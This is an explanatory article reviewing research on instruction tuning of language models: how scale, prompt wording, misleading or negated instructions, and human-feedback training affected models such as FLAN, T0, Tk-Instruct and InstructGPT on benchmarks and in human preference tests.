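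Rank classification removes this advantage because it compares only the permitted answers. T0's evaluation used rank classification throughout, and the small T0 still improved on several datasets. FLAN's classification tests used it too, so the scoring method can't explain the disagreement between their results.

The models' architecture and pretraining are harder to rule out as an explanation. FLAN's base models are decoder-only, while T0, Tk-Instruct and BART are encoder-decoder models that first learned to restore missing or damaged text. Sanh and colleagues point to earlier evidence that this kind of pretraining is much more effective than ordinary text prediction, so a small T5 may start with more ability for instruction tuning to build on. This explanation fits all the results in the four papers, but none of them compares both kinds of model with the same pretraining data and training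 tasks, so some other difference could be the cause.

### The starting point matters too

One such difference is how well the models did before tuning. T5 performed so poorly that training could hardly make it worse.

| Dataset | Guessing | Untuned T5, 11B | Untuned LaMDA-PT, 137B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | 50.0 | 51.8 | 73.3 |
| COPA | 50.0 | 55.0 | 90.0 |
| StoryCloze | 50.0 | 48.9 | 79.5 |
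| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 27.7 | 57.0 |
| Winogrande | 50.0 | 50.7 | 68.3 |

LaMDA-PT's lead over the untuned T5 comes partly from its much larger size and partly from its prompts. Sanh and colleagues gave the untuned T5 the same instructions as T0, although base models handle such instructions badly. Wei and colleagues considered natural instructions unsuitable for an untuned model, so they gave LaMDA-PT the prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3. If they also used these prompts in the size experiment, tuning had to improve on a base model that already had suitable prompts.

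T5 was also unusually bad at continuing text. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 6.2%, while the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 72.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the models had different versions of the test and GPT-3 may have seen more than half of the passages in pretraining. But on GPT-3's version, with a fill-in-the-blank prompt, T5 still scored only 10.7%, and T0 scored 40.5%. Tuning may therefore have helped T5 partly by providing basic practice at producing a sensible answer, which a decoder-only model gets from pretraining.

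If a tuned model scores 60% on a test with two possible answers and its base model scores 50%, tuning appears to have added 10 points. But if the base model could score 65% with a better prompt, the same tuned model is 5 points worse. FLAN's loss and T0's gain at small sizes could partly reflect differences in how well the base models were prompted.

That can't be the full explanation, because the small T0 did better than just match a well-prompted base model on StoryCloze. It scored 85.1%, while the untuned LaMDA-PT, with 137 billion parameters, scored 79.5%.

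### Is there a minimum size?

Wei and colleagues write that the benefits of instruction tuning "emerge only with sufficient model scale". An "emergent ability" is one that larger models have and small models lack, especially if it appears abruptly. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real, because the scoring method can make a gradual improvement look sudden.

Rank classification can make gradual improvement look sudden. The correct answer for the record about the man in the hat is "maybe". Suppose four models of increasing size all give "yes" a probability of 0.40, but give "maybe" probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.39 and 0.41. The first three models score zero on this record and the fourth scores one, although the last increase in probability was the smallest. Over a whole dataset, the jumps may come at different model sizes and average out, but scores on a difficult dataset can stay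 near chance while the models slowly improve.

A coarse score can hide a small improvement, which might explain why the small T0 shows no gain on ANLI. But it doesn't usually turn an improvement into a loss, so it is a poor explanation for FLAN's small models, which got worse.

FLAN's size experiment measures the gain from tuning, while Tk-Instruct's results mainly show the performance that tuned models reach. That performance rises steadily with model size and shows no sign of a minimum. T0's results show that both gain and performance depend on the task. On StoryCloze, the 3-billion-parameter model gained a great deal and reached a high score. On ANLI, Winogrande and the word sense test, it gained nothing and stayed at chance, while the 11-billion-parameter model improved. T0's method therefore needed a model with more than 3 billion parameters for those tasks.

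Instruction tuning can help models with far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0 improved on new tasks, and the 770-million-parameter version of Tk-Instruct outscored far larger base models. With a particular base model and training method, however, tuning can fail to help below a certain size, or even do harm, and harder tasks may need larger models. The sizes at which this happened to FLAN and T0 apply to base models from 2022 or earlier. A newer base model with 1 billion parameters may have more ability for tuning to draw out, so neither 8 billion nor 3 billion is a boundary for language models in general.

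## Do the models follow the instruction or only recognise the kind of task?

An instruction-tuned model can reach the right answer by working out the task from the instruction, as a person would. It can also recognise a familiar kind of task from the form of the input and the permitted answers, and make little use of what the instruction means. In the record about the man in the hat, the model receives two similar sentences and a choice of "yes", "maybe" and "no". It could guess from these alone that it should compare the sentences, whatever question appears between them.

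Ordinary test scores can't show whether a model follows the instruction or only recognises the kind of task, because both lead to the same answer when the instruction is correct. Researchers therefore removed or changed the instruction.

| Change to the instruction | If the model follows instructions | If it only recognises the kind of task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | The score falls sharply | The score falls only where the rest of the prompt doesn't reveal the task or the permitted answers |
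| Misleading (asks for a different task) | The model does the other task, so it scores near chance on the original one | The score hardly changes |
| Reworded with the same meaning | The score hardly changes | The score falls if the wording is unlike those in training |
| Negated (asks for a wrong answer) | The model gives a wrong answer | The model still gives the right answer |

### Training without instructions

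To test whether FLAN's gains came entirely from training on many tasks, Wei and colleagues trained two versions without instructions. One received only inputs and answers, so a translation example had "The dog runs." as its input and the French sentence as its answer. The other also received the names of the task and dataset before the input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs."

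| Training prompts | Test prompts | NLI | Reading comprehension | Questions from memory | Translation | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

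The version trained on bare inputs scored almost 18 points below FLAN, but it was at a disadvantage because its test prompts contained instructions and its training prompts did not. The last row is a fairer comparison because the training and test prompts had the same format, and the model still scored 8 points below FLAN.

NLI is the exception, with 60.2 for dataset names and 56.2 for instructions. Almost all of the difference comes from CB, which has only 56 test items. The model with dataset names scored 83.9 on it, while FLAN averaged 64.1 over its templates and reached 83.9 with the best one. On the other four NLI datasets, the averages work out at 54.3 for names and 54.2 for instructions, so instructions had no advantage there either. They helped on the other three types of task, but a label like "Translation: WMT'14 to French" is already a short instruction, so this experiment mostly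 compares a label with a sentence.

Mishra and colleagues tested the parts of an instruction separately by training and testing BART with different fields from the Natural Instructions format. They measured its performance in ROUGE-L.

| BART receives | Writing questions | Classification | Small edits to a text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction | 26 | 0 | 33 |
| One-sentence command | 27 | 7 | 34 |
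| Command and definition | 35 | 50 | 36 |
| Command and things to avoid | 33 | 4 | 58 |
| Command and cautions | 38 | 16 | 49 |
| Command and positive examples | 53 | 14 | 17 |
| Full instruction | 46 | 52 | 35 |

The definition raised BART's classification score from 7 to 50, while the list of things to avoid was the most helpful field for small edits. When Mishra's team asked people which fields they needed, they named the same field for each category, as one would expect if BART used the content of each field.

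A simpler explanation for the jump in classification is that the task definition normally lists the permitted labels, and a model that knows the two possible labels can score about 50 by guessing. Settling this required separating the labels from the rest of the definition, or keeping the labels and changing the question.

### Misleading instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 NLI templates of five kinds and tested them mainly on RTE, with "yes" and "no" as the answers. Webson had also worked on T0.

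| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
| --- | --- |
| Proper | Are we justified in saying that "…"? |
| Mildly misleading | Can that be paraphrased as: "…"? |
| Strongly misleading | Is this a sports news? |
| Irrelevant | If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. |
| Empty | None, only the premise and the hypothesis |

Without solved examples, the untuned models (including GPT-3) scored barely above chance with every template, so only the T0 results are informative. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did not do significantly better with proper templates than with misleading or irrelevant ones. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did better with proper templates than with strongly misleading or irrelevant ones, but not significantly better than with mildly misleading ones. Only T0++, the version that BigScience trained on the most datasets, did significantly better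 with proper templates than with every other kind.

T0++ still scored far higher with some bad templates than it would have by following them. With the question "Is that grammatically correct?" it scored 78%, the same as with a proper NLI question. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered the question would have scored 52.7%. The paraphrase template is a similar case. In a sample of 30 RTE pairs, Webson and Pavlick counted 17 entailments but only one paraphrase, so a model that followed the instruction would have been right on about 14. T0's training had included paraphrase detection, so the task was not new to it.

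The irrelevant templates are weaker evidence. T0++ scored 72% with a remark about Middle English inflections between the two sentences, and Webson and Pavlick find it difficult to imagine a person doing so well. But someone who had to answer "yes" or "no" after two related sentences and a stray remark might well guess that the question was whether one sentence followed from the other. The grammar template requires no guessing because it contains a clear question, yet the model answers a different one.

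Webson and Pavlick think the models did not simply ignore the prompt, because empty templates did much worse than irrelevant ones, and most models did worse with at least one kind of misleading template. They also fine-tuned models on a few labelled examples and varied the answer words. ALBERT, a small model without instruction tuning, scored 22 points lower after 32 examples when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned NLI faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper question with "cat" and "dog". These models evidently relied more on the answer words than on the question to learn the task.

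### How much of a definition does a model need?

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, cut the definition of each classification task in Super-NaturalInstructions down to its list of labels. For tasks where the model writes its own answer, they deleted the definition. They kept the two solved examples in each prompt. A T5 with 770 million parameters, trained and tested on these stripped prompts, did almost as well as one trained and tested on prompts with full definitions.

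In a second experiment, they replaced the solved example in the training prompts with a wrong one, whose answer had the right form but didn't fit the input. When the test prompts had correct examples, this made almost no difference to the scores if the model trained on at most 50 records per task. With 200 records per task, training with correct examples gave slightly better scores. Wrong examples in the test prompts did lower the scores, so the model used the examples in those prompts.

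Kung and Peng then looked at where the gains on classification came from. The untuned T5 gave the exact stored answer 12.8% of the time, and 27% of its answers were permitted labels. After training on a single record per task, those figures rose to 43% and 97%. Picking a permitted label at random scores 42.6%. With 200 records per task, the model reached 52%, a gain of 39 points over the untuned T5. Random guessing among the permitted labels would have achieved about 30 of those points.

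However, results from a model trained on stripped prompts show that the definition is unnecessary, but not that a model trained on full definitions ignores them. Two solved examples often make a task clear, and a model that receives little else in training will learn to depend on them.

Kung and Peng showed this difference with Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions with machine-written answers. When they stripped the definitions only at test time, Alpaca's score on tasks with free-form answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8. When they first trained it on the dataset, the versions trained with full and stripped prompts scored only 3 points apart. So Alpaca used the definitions when it had them, but could learn to do almost as well without the full definitions.

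In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test. They sorted the content of every English definition in Super-NaturalInstructions into eight categories, then retrained three models with some of that content removed. All prompts again included two solved examples, and the scores are in ROUGE-L.

| Definition | BART-Large, about 400M | T5-Large, 770M | T5-XL, 3B |
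| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| Without details beyond the main description | 39.8 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Without any description of the input | 39.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Without information about labels | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Same words in random order | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| A form with the task's category, domain, reasoning type and labels | 40.5 | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| None | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |

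When the label information was removed from the definition, the models did no better than with no definition at all. A version with a few keywords worked about as well as the full text, as we would expect if the models were only recognising the kind of task. But for the largest model, scrambling the words removed more than half of the definition's benefit, so that model must have used the word order as well as the words themselves.

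The best evidence that models use the meaning of a definition comes from two smaller deletions. Yin and colleagues removed either the list of labels or the explanations of the labels, and divided the classification tasks by whether the labels had occurred in training. For familiar labels, removing the list had no effect, but removing the explanations lowered performance by 13 points. The word "yes" can mean "entailed" in one task and "offensive" in another, and a model that only recognised a yes/no task would not need the explanation. For unfamiliar labels, removing the list caused the larger drop, 16 points.

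This seems to contradict Kung and Peng's finding that removing the explanations lowered scores only a little. Model size may partly explain the difference. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, removing the explanations lowered the classification score of the 770-million-parameter T5 by less than 3 points, but that of the 3-billion-parameter T5 by almost 10. Size can't be the whole explanation, since LLaMA with 7 billion parameters lost less than 3 points on stripped prompts in Kung and Peng's experiments. The two teams also used different test tasks and scored classification differently.

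For the test without retraining, Yin and colleagues trained models on full definitions, then had a program delete phrases at test time and keep each deletion that didn't lower the score. With only 41% of the text left, the 3-billion-parameter T5's score rose from 50.3 to 53.1 on fresh examples. The program often deleted even the main verb, so the remaining text was no longer a sentence a person could follow.

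I wouldn't conclude from this that the model had ignored the other 59%.

The program used 100 labelled examples per task to choose its deletions, so it was in effect searching for a better prompt. If removing a phrase raises the score, the phrase must have had some effect on the model.

### Negated instructions

For nine datasets, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, wrote a second prompt that asked for the opposite, so that "Generate the correct answer to the following question" became "Generate the incorrect answer to the following question". A model that picks the same option under both prompts averages exactly 50%, because if it scores 80% on the ordinary prompts, for example, it scores 20% on the negated ones.

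GPT-3 and OPT averaged about 50% at every size, because larger models did better on the ordinary prompts but worse by a similar amount on the negated ones. Training on instructions helped only a little, since larger versions of T0 and InstructGPT also did worse on negated prompts. Three 13-year-olds who did a sample of the same tasks averaged 31 points more than the best method. Fine-tuning small OPT models on negated prompts taught them to give wrong answers, but they also gave wrong answers to the ordinary prompts, so the average stayed at about 50%.

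The scoring probably makes the models look worse than they were. A model's answer was apparently taken to be whichever listed option it gave the highest probability, and a question has far more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model follows the instruction to answer incorrectly and gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.05. The other 0.95 is spread over hundreds of wrong answers, and the listed one gets 0.01. The model is marked as failing, although it would have written a wrong answer 95% of the time. This applies mainly to the open questions. In COPA, an inappropriate ending could also be almost anything, but the children had no trouble choosing between the same two endings.

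### Unfamiliar wordings

A model that follows instructions should handle a new wording of a familiar request. FLAN's scores on CB varied a great deal between templates, but GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, also had scores on RTE that depended on the wording. Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't show on its own that tuned models depend on what they saw in training.

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, compared instruction wordings from the training data with new ones. They collected 319 instructions for tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench, written by 36 graduate students in NLP.

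| Model | Wordings from training | New wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5, 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Flan-T5, 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| T0++, 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 |
| Alpaca, 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 |

The average drops are 2 to 6 points, but some models dropped more on particular kinds of task. Alpaca lost 14 to 16 points on tasks with several categories, and T0++ lost 11 on yes/no tasks. Most models lost less than a point on MMLU, where all the questions have the same format. Sun and colleagues found that the students' instructions for MMLU produced internal representations close to those of the training instructions. The gap between old and new wordings did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

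Some of the students' instructions may have been less clear than the published ones, but that can't explain another of Sun and colleagues' results. On seven BIG-bench datasets, they gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 an instruction it had seen in training, written for a completely different task with the same form of answer. On average, this instruction worked better than correct ones the model hadn't seen.

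Models can depend on the prompt's format in the same way. In the Super-NaturalInstructions experiments, a T5 trained only on definitions did poorly with prompts that had only solved examples, and one trained only on examples did poorly with prompts that had only definitions.

### Was the ability there before tuning?

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on responses without the corresponding instructions, and the models still followed instructions. Models trained on instructions from a narrow domain such as poetry also wrote recipes on request. Finally, they wrote a simple rule-based language model by hand and multiplied its probabilities by those of a base model. The combined model also followed instructions.

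Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model already connects instructions with suitable responses, and that very simple changes to its output can reveal this. If so, training on stripped or wrong prompts provides little evidence about whether the finished model can follow a good one, because it may have learned to do so in pretraining. Kung and Peng mention the same possibility among the limitations of their study.

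Training FLAN without instructions lowered its score by 18 points, which looks like a counterexample. But that version of FLAN learned to map bare inputs to a dataset's answers, which may have taught it to treat any text it was given as input. A model trained only on responses doesn't learn to do this. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies compared the two methods on the same base model.

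### Which models follow instructions?

Task recognition explains nearly all of the smallest models' performance. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with a misleading question as with a proper one, and the 770-million-parameter T5 did almost as well without task definitions as long as it had the labels and two examples.

Larger models made more use of the instruction text. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, including a definition raised BART-Large's score by 1.5 points, T5-Large's by 4 and T5-XL's by over 9. T0++ performed better on average with proper instructions than with bad ones, but the smaller T0 did not. These models followed instructions in part: they used the labels, the labels' meanings and some of the wording, but did the usual task when the instruction asked for something unusual.

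With negated instructions, by contrast, larger models did worse. The two results conflict less than they seem to. A larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability, which a single word such as "incorrect" has to outweigh, whereas a definition usually points to the same answer as the rest of the prompt. A model can therefore get better at using instructions that agree with the answer it already favours and worse at following those that don't.

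It is less clear whether FLAN follows instructions or only recognises the kind of task. Its ablation shows that training on instructions helped, but it varied the format of the prompts and never tested instructions that conflicted with the expected task. The models tested with misleading, negated and reworded instructions all date from 2023 or earlier, and the much stronger models released since may not fail in the same ways.

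## Which did people find more helpful: models trained on research tasks or on human feedback?

The experiments so far scored models on research tasks, mostly by comparing each answer with a stored one. Such scores don't show whether someone who wants a letter or a list of ideas would be happy with the result. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had human raters compare answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human demonstrations and rankings, with answers from versions of the same base model trained on the FLAN and T0 data. The raters preferred InstructGPT's answers nearly four times out of five.

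Wang and colleagues tested the models on very different tasks, from Super-NaturalInstructions, and got the opposite result. Their Tk-Instruct, which was trained on research tasks, beat InstructGPT by almost 10 points with a sixteenth of the parameters.

### OpenAI's test

Ouyang's team started every model from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and changed only what came after.

| Model | Training on top of GPT-3 |
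| --- | --- |
| FLAN-trained | 896,000 examples from the FLAN data |
| T0-trained | 896,000 examples from the data for T0++, the T0 version with the most datasets |
| Demonstration-trained | Answers that people wrote to about 13,000 prompts |
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning with a reward model that had learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts |

The FLAN-trained and T0-trained models are not Google's FLAN or BigScience's T0, which had other base models. The T0 data is about 80 times as large as the FLAN data, so the team used a sample of it to keep the amounts comparable.

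OpenAI tried more than one training setting for each of these two models and kept the version whose answers to users' prompts the reward model scored highest. The reward model predicts what raters will like, so this choice should have helped both models. On the FLAN data, the reward stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so longer training would probably not have changed the outcome.

The test prompts came from OpenAI customers who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. None of these customers had prompts in the training data. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, graded the answers from 1 to 7 and ranked them. Their instructions usually put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, so the ratings measure more than helpfulness. In close cases, the contractors were to choose the answer they would rather get from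 a customer assistant.

| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first model |
| --- | --- |
| InstructGPT against FLAN-trained GPT-3 | 78% |
| InstructGPT against T0-trained GPT-3 | 79% |
| InstructGPT against demonstration-trained GPT-3 | 73% |
| FLAN-trained against demonstration-trained GPT-3 | 30% |
| T0-trained against demonstration-trained GPT-3 | 27% |
| InstructGPT against plain GPT-3 | 85% |
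| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix | 71% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 4 points. On the seven-point scale, plain GPT-3 scored lowest. The models trained on FLAN and T0 did better, about as well as GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix before the user's request. The model trained on demonstrations scored higher than these, and InstructGPT scored highest.

Training GPT-3 on nearly 900,000 examples from research tasks made it more useful to customers, but no more than adding a good prefix to the prompt did. Two of the researchers had found that prefix in a competition, after each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3.

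The FLAN-trained and T0-trained models lost about seven in ten comparisons with the demonstration-trained model, so Ouyang and colleagues understate the gap when they call them "slightly worse" in their introduction.

### What the customers asked for

The contractors also sorted a large set of customers' prompts by what the customer seemed to want.

| Use | Share of prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Generating text | 45.6% |
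| Questions with no text to consult | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Text generation and brainstorming make up 57% of the prompts, while classification and both kinds of question answering make up about 18%. The balance is very different in the FLAN and T0 data, and Ouyang's team attribute the result partly to this mismatch. Researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can score, and a program can check a label far more easily than a short story.

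Their other reason is the variety of the inputs. One typical request in the paper is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", and another asks for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. A research dataset, by contrast, contains thousands of records of the same kind. FLAN's reversed templates did train the model to write longer texts, but writing thousands of movie reviews gives a model little practice with requests like these.

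OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) draws the same conclusion, that academic tasks don't fully represent how people use deployed models. InstructGPT's 78% win rate therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts. If the FLAN-trained model did as well as InstructGPT on classification and question answering, it would have to win about 16% of the other comparisons to reach 22% overall. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, its overall share would then be 33%. The paper doesn't break down the preferences by type of request, so the real figures could be quite different, but InstructGPT's lead would probably shrink on a more academic set of prompts.

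Ouyang and colleagues write that the broadest instruction-following model would train on both kinds of data. Their own project combined the two on a small scale, since their reward model started from a GPT-3 that had trained on nine public datasets, including one for NLI. But a reward model that started from plain GPT-3 gave similar results.

### How much came from the data and how much from reinforcement learning?

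All the models in OpenAI's test started from GPT-3, so the differences between them must come from the later training. The demonstration-trained model also lets us split that training into two steps, because it learned by ordinary supervised training, like the FLAN-trained model.

People preferred the model trained on demonstrations to the one trained on FLAN data 70% of the time. When reinforcement learning was added, they preferred the resulting model to the demonstration-trained one 73% of the time. These are odds of about 2.4 to 1 and 2.8 to 1, so the two improvements look similar in size.

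The odds from the two steps don't multiply to the overall odds, though. If every answer had a quality on a single scale, as the reward model assumes, they would multiply to 6.5 to 1, and raters would prefer InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model 87% of the time. Raters actually preferred it 78% of the time, or 3.5 to 1. An answer can be better in one respect and worse in another, and raters may have weighed these differently from one comparison to the next. These results therefore don't justify attributing an exact percentage of the gap between the models to either step.

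Nor does either step change only one thing. The demonstrations differ from the FLAN data in at least three ways:

- The prompts are requests, most of them written by contractors, instead of dataset records.
- People wrote the answers to be helpful, whereas many of the stored answers in a dataset are labels.
- Some of the prompts come from OpenAI's customers, who also supplied the test prompts.

To separate these, someone could have asked contractors to write full, helpful answers to FLAN's prompts and trained GPT-3 on those. Ouyang's team didn't do this. What their experiment does establish is that the amount of data wasn't decisive, because demonstrations for 13,000 prompts did better than 896,000 dataset examples. (The demonstration-trained model went through its data 16 times, but that still comes to fewer than a quarter as many examples.)

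The reinforcement learning step added new human judgements as well as a new training method, since the reward model had learned from rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. More demonstrations might have achieved some of the same gain. Reinforcement learning also took more computing. Training the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the demonstrations alone and 60 for InstructGPT, both far less than the 3,640 OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

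### Whose prompts and whose preferences?

The test favoured InstructGPT in several ways. The customers who supplied the prompts had been using an earlier InstructGPT model, which had learned from demonstrations. People use a tool for jobs it seems good at, so these prompts probably suited the newer model. Ouyang and colleagues recognised that this could be unfair to GPT-3, so they repeated the comparison with GPT-3 using prompts that customers had written for it, and the results hardly changed. They don't report the same check for the FLAN-trained and T0-trained models.

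The customers weren't typical users of language models either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The team also left out prompts from businesses that had built products on the models. A company that sorts thousands of support messages a day would need classification far more than someone trying out the Playground, so the 3.5% in the table may understate demand for classification.

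The raters are the more obvious problem. The same group of contractors had written demonstrations and ranked answers for the training data, so they were in part judging how well a model had learned their own tastes. They also followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, who answered their questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who filled in a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater. They also had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer wanted.

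To check for this bias, the team hired other raters who had produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. The paper gives no such figures for the FLAN-trained and T0-trained models. However, those two models did no better than GPT-3 with a prefix, and none of the three had trained on the contractors' answers. Raters' preference for answers like their own therefore can't explain why training on research tasks brought so little improvement, although it may have widened InstructGPT's lead.

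### The opposite result on Super-NaturalInstructions

Wang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on the same 119 English tasks as Tk-Instruct. Each prompt contained the task's definition and two solved examples.

| Model | Parameters | Further training | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, with extra text prediction | 11 billion | None | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | Research tasks | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | None | 45.0 |
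| InstructGPT | 175 billion | Human feedback | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | Research tasks | 62.0 |
| T5, trained on the test tasks | 11 billion | The test tasks' own data | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct had an even larger lead in other languages. On 35 non-English tasks, a multilingual version with 13 billion parameters scored 66.1, compared with 52.8 for InstructGPT. Ignoring the question and copying the answer from one of the solved examples scores 50.3 on these tasks, only 2.5 points below InstructGPT.

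InstructGPT scored 7 points higher than GPT-3 on these research tasks, so human feedback evidently didn't make GPT-3 worse at them. T0 scored only 2 points higher than T5, so training on research tasks didn't guarantee a large improvement.

The table is weaker evidence than OpenAI's test about which training data is better, because T5 and GPT-3 differ in size, architecture and pretraining, and nobody trained GPT-3 on Super-NaturalInstructions or T5 on OpenAI's data. The InstructGPT and GPT-3 scores also come from only 20 items per task. However, InstructGPT could have had an advantage if some of the test tasks were in its training data, which OpenAI had not released.

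There is also some doubt about which version of InstructGPT this was. Wang's team used text-davinci-001 through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI said the models on the service had learned from the same human feedback as those in the paper, but by a "slightly different training method". It later described that method as supervised training on demonstrations and on model answers that had received the top grade of 7. If that is right, this comparison involved human feedback but no reinforcement learning.

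Tk-Instruct had two advantages that have little to do with how useful its answers would be to a customer. All 757 of its training tasks used the same prompt layout as the test tasks, and the test tasks, though of new types, came from the same project. InstructGPT's training prompts were mostly direct requests, so the unfamiliar style may have lowered its score, as it probably lowered T0's.

Tk-Instruct also benefited because at least six of the twelve types of test task, including NLI and coreference, call for a label or a similarly short answer. It had been trained on hundreds of tasks with short answers, while InstructGPT's raters had rewarded it for answers that a customer would like to read.

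### One prompt, two rankings

Suppose someone asks "Is it safe to leave cooked rice out overnight?" and the stored answer is "No". One model replies "No". Another replies "No. Rice can carry bacteria that survive cooking and multiply at room temperature, so put leftovers in the fridge soon."

In its usual form, ROUGE-L is

score = 100 × 2 × (length of the longest shared word sequence) / (words in the answer + words in the stored answer)

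Each reply shares one word with the stored answer. The one-word reply scores 100 × 2 / (1 + 1) = 100, and the 20-word reply scores 100 × 2 / (20 + 1), or about 10. Most people would prefer the longer reply because it includes a reason and advice on what to do. But its ROUGE-L score is only about 10 points higher than that of "Yes", a wrong answer that could make someone ill.

People apparently ranked the models in much the same way as ROUGE-L did, which is some evidence that the metric did not underrate InstructGPT. Wang's team showed crowdworkers a model's answer next to the stored one, for ten items from each of 60 tasks, and asked which was better. The crowdworkers rated Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the stored one in 77% of cases. Across the rated models, the correlation between these judgements and ROUGE-L was 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect match, though a high correlation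 is less remarkable with only a handful of models.

The difference between human and automatic scoring therefore can't explain the two results by itself. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks the models were given. The crowdworkers had a definition of what the answer should look like. If the question about rice had ended with "Answer yes or no", many people would have preferred the plain "No" as well. OpenAI's raters seldom had such a definition, and a request for a story or five ideas has no single right answer.

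Training on human feedback may also teach a model to hedge when a plain answer would be better. When Ouyang's team asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedges like this partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model learned to score such answers highly.

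### What human feedback cost on public benchmarks

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made GPT-3 worse at several research tasks. OpenAI calls this an "alignment tax", meaning that a model loses some ability when its developers train it to do what people want. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. The training then maximises

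average of [r(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log p(t)

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text. The model p₀ has learned only from demonstrations, and β sets the penalty for moving away from p₀. The added last term rewards the model for still predicting passages *t* from GPT-3's pretraining text, and γ sets its weight. InstructGPT uses γ = 27.8. With γ = 0, the model trains on only the reward and the penalty.

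The table shows zero-shot results for the largest models. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and the F1 score measures how much the wording of its answer overlaps with the reference answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Demonstration-trained | Reinforcement learning, γ = 0 | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
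| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (% correct) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Training on text prediction recovered almost four fifths of the loss on SQuADv2 and about two thirds of the loss in translation. InstructGPT ended up scoring higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Text prediction helped little on DROP, where most of the loss came from training on demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning.

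Ouyang's team also tried a simpler remedy, raising β to keep the model closer to its starting point. On the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, they raised it to 100 times the normal value, but the benchmark scores still didn't fully recover and the reward fell sharply.

OpenAI wrote when announcing InstructGPT that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities", as measured on academic tests. This claim is too strong for the zero-shot results, and OpenAI acknowledges in the paper that InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation.

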